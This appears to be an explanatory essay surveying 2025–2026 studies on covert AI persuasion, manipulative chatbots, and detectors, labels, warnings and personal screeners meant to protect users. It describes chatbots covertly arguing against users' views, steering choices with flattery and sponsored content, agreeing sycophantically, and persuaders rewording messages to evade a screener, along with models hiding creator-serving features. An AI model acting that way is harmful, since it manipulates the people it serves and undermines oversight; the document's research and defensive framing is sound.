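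A company might also try to persuade people secretly while they use its chatbot for other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, with 3,160 American voters who used a chatbot the researchers had built. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point shift could easily be chance, although a more sensitive three-question measure showed a small effect that was just statistically significant.

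The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Even among people who received the argument, the estimated effect was only about a fifth as large as in the open conversation. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words on basic income compared with 212 in the open conversation.

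A determined company might achieve more, because it could train a model to persuade, while Velez and colleagues only gave theirs a deliberately restrained instruction. But the experiment also made persuasion easier than usual, because the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views.

### What a detector would need

| What a detector needs | Scams | AI persuasion |
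|---|---|---|
| An agreed definition of harm | Deception to obtain money or passwords | People disagree about when persuasion becomes manipulation |
| A recognisable signal | A false identity, a suspicious link or a request for payment | Often only a fluent, one-sided argument |
| A known base rate | Rough figures from police and surveys | Few measurements, which vary by subject |
| A moment to interrupt | Before the victim pays or types a password | Often none, unless the person is about to vote, buy or donate |
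| Feedback on errors | A victim, bank or wrongly flagged business can often settle the question | Nobody knows what the person would otherwise have believed |

Even researchers who study manipulation disagree about what counts as manipulation. For *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers independently labelled the tactics in 100 replies from a chatbot that the team had instructed to manipulate people. Their agreement scored between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels agreed with theirs barely more than chance, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11.

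People agree more on whether a chatbot is being manipulative when the manipulation is obvious. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) scripted a chatbot to use five tactics, including flattery and biased praise for a brand. For example, it described one hotel warmly in two or three sentences and its rival in one plain sentence. Agreement between two coders on whether a reply contained any of the tactics was 0.78. A company that wanted to steer its customers would probably be less obvious.

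A scammer eventually has to ask for money, a password or some other action, but a persuader may only want to change what someone thinks. The number of claims in an answer predicts persuasion well, but it would make a poor warning sign because users often ask for long, factual answers.

False alarms are a serious problem too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues used Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to monitor their chatbot. Each participant received 28 replies, ten of them scripted to contain a tactic. On average, the monitor caught nearly nine of the ten but also flagged between four and five of the other 18. Most of those extra flags were probably mistakes, since human coders found a tactic in only 2% of the replies scripted as neutral.

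About two thirds of the monitor's warnings were therefore correct, in a test where more than a third of the replies were manipulative. If only one reply in 30 were manipulative, about one warning in nine would be correct. Even that base rate may be too high for political persuasion. Velez and colleagues' chatbot was instructed to raise its subject, and did so in about one conversation in 30. They also cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude were about elections and voting, and about 0.01% were requests for advice on how to vote. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) argues for measuring how often models manipulate as well as how well the manipulation works. Anyone designing a detector would need to know how often models manipulate to predict what share of its warnings would be correct.

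A bank can hold a suspicious payment while the customer reconsiders, but an opinion can change gradually over many conversations. Protection might matter most just before a decision. In the covert experiment, people who had an opening for the argument within a day of the final survey showed nearly three times the average effect. Velez and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, and those people may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, the result is consistent with the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, and it suggests that the risk is greatest in the last days before an election.

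Developers of persuasion detectors also lack confirmed cases to learn from, like those in the police records that LG Uplus used. An experiment can show that a chatbot changed a group's average opinion, but it can't identify which members would have changed their minds anyway.

### Which cases resemble scams

Scam defences carry over best when an AI system lies about who it is. If an AI voice imitates a relative or a politician, the listener can call back on a known number, much as Android plans to check with banks whether they placed a call.

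A fraudulent charity appeal also resembles an ordinary scam, because it ends with a payment that a bank can examine. But software that checks only the text may not be able to tell it from an honest appeal. The AI that raised money for Save the Children used concrete facts about what donations achieve, and a fake charity could use similar words. Checking who owns the receiving account would be more reliable than judging the language.

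False factual claims are harder, though software can help. Few people could check 37 claims during a 14-minute conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues checked them with software that extracted each claim and searched the web for evidence. But an argument containing only true claims can still mislead if it leaves out the strongest evidence on the other side.

If a company secretly instructs its chatbot to favour one side, outsiders may be able to tell from its answers. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Subtler changes would be harder to spot in one conversation, but Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits that compare a chatbot's responses to the same prompts over time. Such audits could protect every user without auditors reading anyone's private conversations.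 They might miss a chatbot that argues only with people whose past conversations suggest they are easy to persuade, because an auditor's test account would have no such history.

Some AI persuasion doesn't resemble a scam. Suppose a campaign's chatbot says it is an AI, names the campaign and uses accurate figures to argue for lower taxes. A detector would have no deception to find. The chatbot's long replies might inform voters or overwhelm them, and people can reasonably disagree about whether to discourage its use. A warning on the chatbot would also help the campaign's opponents, much as a warning against one party's canvassers would.

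### Labels and warnings

The simplest proposal is to tell people when an AI wrote something. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans, who each read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and some saw no label. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. The labels made no detectable difference to this rise, although 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it. Compared with no label, the AI label is unlikely to have reduced the effect by more than about 1.7 points.

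The experiment dates from mid-2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since. A 2024 survey of the research, *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, found mixed results in earlier studies. In one study, people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. But people can give an argument a low rating and still be persuaded by it.

Warnings about flattery have had similarly weak effects. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner saying "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. Banners warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong reduced trust in it, but left people about as sure that they had been in the right and no more willing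 to make amends. The results don't rule out a small benefit. If there is none, the banners could do harm by making people feel protected when they are not.

A warning about persuasion itself worked much better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans took part. Participants talked to an AI that tried to change their political views. Some were told beforehand that people can prompt a language model to persuade, and that it may emphasise one side of an issue. This warning reduced the change in their views by about 48%. Also telling people which side the AI would argue made no detectable difference. General trust in AI did not fall significantly.

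This warning may have worked because it gave people a reason to suspect that the argument was incomplete, which an author's name does not do. People may find it harder to stay suspicious of a chatbot that tells them they were right all along. Revealing a motive also isn't always enough. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose an e-book with help from a chatbot that promoted sponsored titles. According to a summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence, and fewer than one in four people noticed the steering.

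Orchinik and Rand measured opinions immediately after the conversation, and every warning came before a conversation with an AI that was trying to persuade. On an ordinary chatbot, the same warning would appear mostly before harmless conversations, and people might soon stop reading it.

The warning can also influence opinion. By one of the researchers' estimates, it reduced the change in opinion by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by little more than 1 point when converted to the same scale. An authority that put warnings only on one side's chatbots could therefore have more influence than the covert chatbot did, at least in the short term. A fairer rule would require the same warning on every chatbot instructed to persuade, whatever its side, though it would do little against operators who hide their instructions.

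Warnings may also make good arguments less persuasive. Conversations with AI have reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and a warning that made people resist accurate evidence in those conversations would be harmful. Orchinik and Rand recommend testing for this effect.

### Alerts during the conversation

Live alerts can respond to what a chatbot is writing. Smith and colleagues asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. For about half of them, a notice after the third reply warned that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked the replies that used a manipulative tactic, and users could open an explanation. The beliefs of people who received the alerts moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, compared with 15.3 points for those who didn't, a reduction of 78%.

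The chatbot wrote down which tactic it planned to use before each reply, and the alert system read that plan, which an outside detector would not be able to do. The researchers had tried a language model that saw only the conversation, but abandoned it because its labels were unreliable. The experiment also did not include a group that saw only the first notice. Given what Orchinik and Rand found, that notice may account for much of the benefit.

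Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested alerts from a monitor that relied only on the text of a chat. A cartoon dog beside the chat barked when the monitor suspected manipulation. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that steered some of their choices. Participants without the dog followed 72% of the steered suggestions, compared with 54% among those who received dismissible alerts. In one choice, half of the participants without the dog picked a more expensive, lower-rated hotel over its alternative, compared with 13% of those with dismissible alerts.

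When people had to write a response before continuing, they followed 63% of the suggestions, which was not clearly different from the share in either group. Two other designs, which explained the tactics in advance, did not significantly reduce the share either. The study mainly measured whether people flagged manipulative replies themselves. No design improved this, and four in five participants flagged none. Each group had only 30 people, and only one of the four designs reduced the share of suggestions people followed, so other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result. They should also check whether the dog makes people reject good suggestions, since it barked at about a quarter of the replies that contained no scripted tactic.

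### A personal AI that screens what its user reads

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, lists "info-defence" alongside biological and cyber defence as a way to prevent an AI takeover, according to Bitcoinist. His examples include Community Notes and prediction markets, where people bet on future events. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario in which AI may take over within a few years, Buterin also envisaged AI tools that analyse persuasive messages for the reader, so that people would have help when facing a highly persuasive system.

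Buterin has since built a version for personal use. It runs on a local computer and can read emails and messages on the encrypted app Signal, but needs its user's approval before sending any. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reports that Buterin hopes for AI that identifies scams by itself, and for open safety tools that serve users rather than companies. The interview *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", which is meant to keep people safe without taking away their freedom to choose.

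WhatsApp is testing something similar, but only for scams. According to its owner, Meta (2026), the optional Scam Alert runs on the user's phone and warns about suspicious messages without sending them elsewhere for analysis.

A personal screener could examine whatever its user reads, whichever company's AI wrote it, and check claims as fast as another AI makes them. People would also have less need to agree on a definition of manipulation. One person could ask for warnings about sales tactics but not politics, and another could ask to see the best opposing argument every time.

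#### Who controls the screener

A company that makes both a chatbot and the tool that screens it has a reason to overlook the chatbot's tactics. Meta has a conflict of interest even over scams, because some of its advertisers are scammers.

An independent screener built on an open model would reduce this conflict, but the model could still have hidden flaws. Buterin has warned that models may contain concealed features that serve their creator under certain conditions, and that most supposedly open-source models are not fully open (CoinGape, *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI Tools Could Become Major Privacy Threat*).

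Crowdsourcing doesn't guarantee that ordinary users stay in control either. According to Indicator, the most active contributor to Community Notes is tied to a security start-up that automatically publishes notes about cryptocurrency scams. Those notes may be accurate and useful, but readers could easily assume that volunteers wrote them.

#### Whether the screener would persuade

A biased screener could be more influential than the chatbot in the covert experiment. That chatbot needed a natural opening, which seldom came. A screener could comment every time its user read about the subject, and the user would expect it to. Experiments with news headlines also found that people tend to follow incorrect labels.

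The bias could be unintentional. If a screener rates conservative arguments as slightly more suspicious than liberal ones, or the reverse, its user will see more warnings about one side. Auditors could test for this bias by giving the screener pairs of arguments that use the same tactics and equally good evidence for opposite conclusions, then comparing how often it warns about each side.

#### Whether a small model can judge a stronger one

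A screener on the user's own device would need a fairly small model. Poonsiriwong and colleagues ran theirs on a server and left a local version for future work. Buterin has used a model half the size of theirs on a laptop, but the laptop had a powerful graphics card, which few people own. He also acknowledges that local models lag behind the best models at complex research and coding. A persuader could also download an open screener and reword a message until it no longer triggered a warning.

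A model weaker than the persuader can still be useful if it doesn't have to judge the whole argument. It could look up who will receive a donation, compare a quotation with its source or search for evidence that the message left out. These tasks depend more on access to reliable sources than on matching the persuader's skill.

The screener could also shorten messages. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the length and speed of the AI's replies, its effect on opinions fell from about 14 points to just under 10. Summarising replies on the reader's side might have a similar effect, but the experiment restricted what the AI wrote, and nobody knows whether condensing its replies afterwards would work as well. Readers would also lose some of the information that made the long replies useful.
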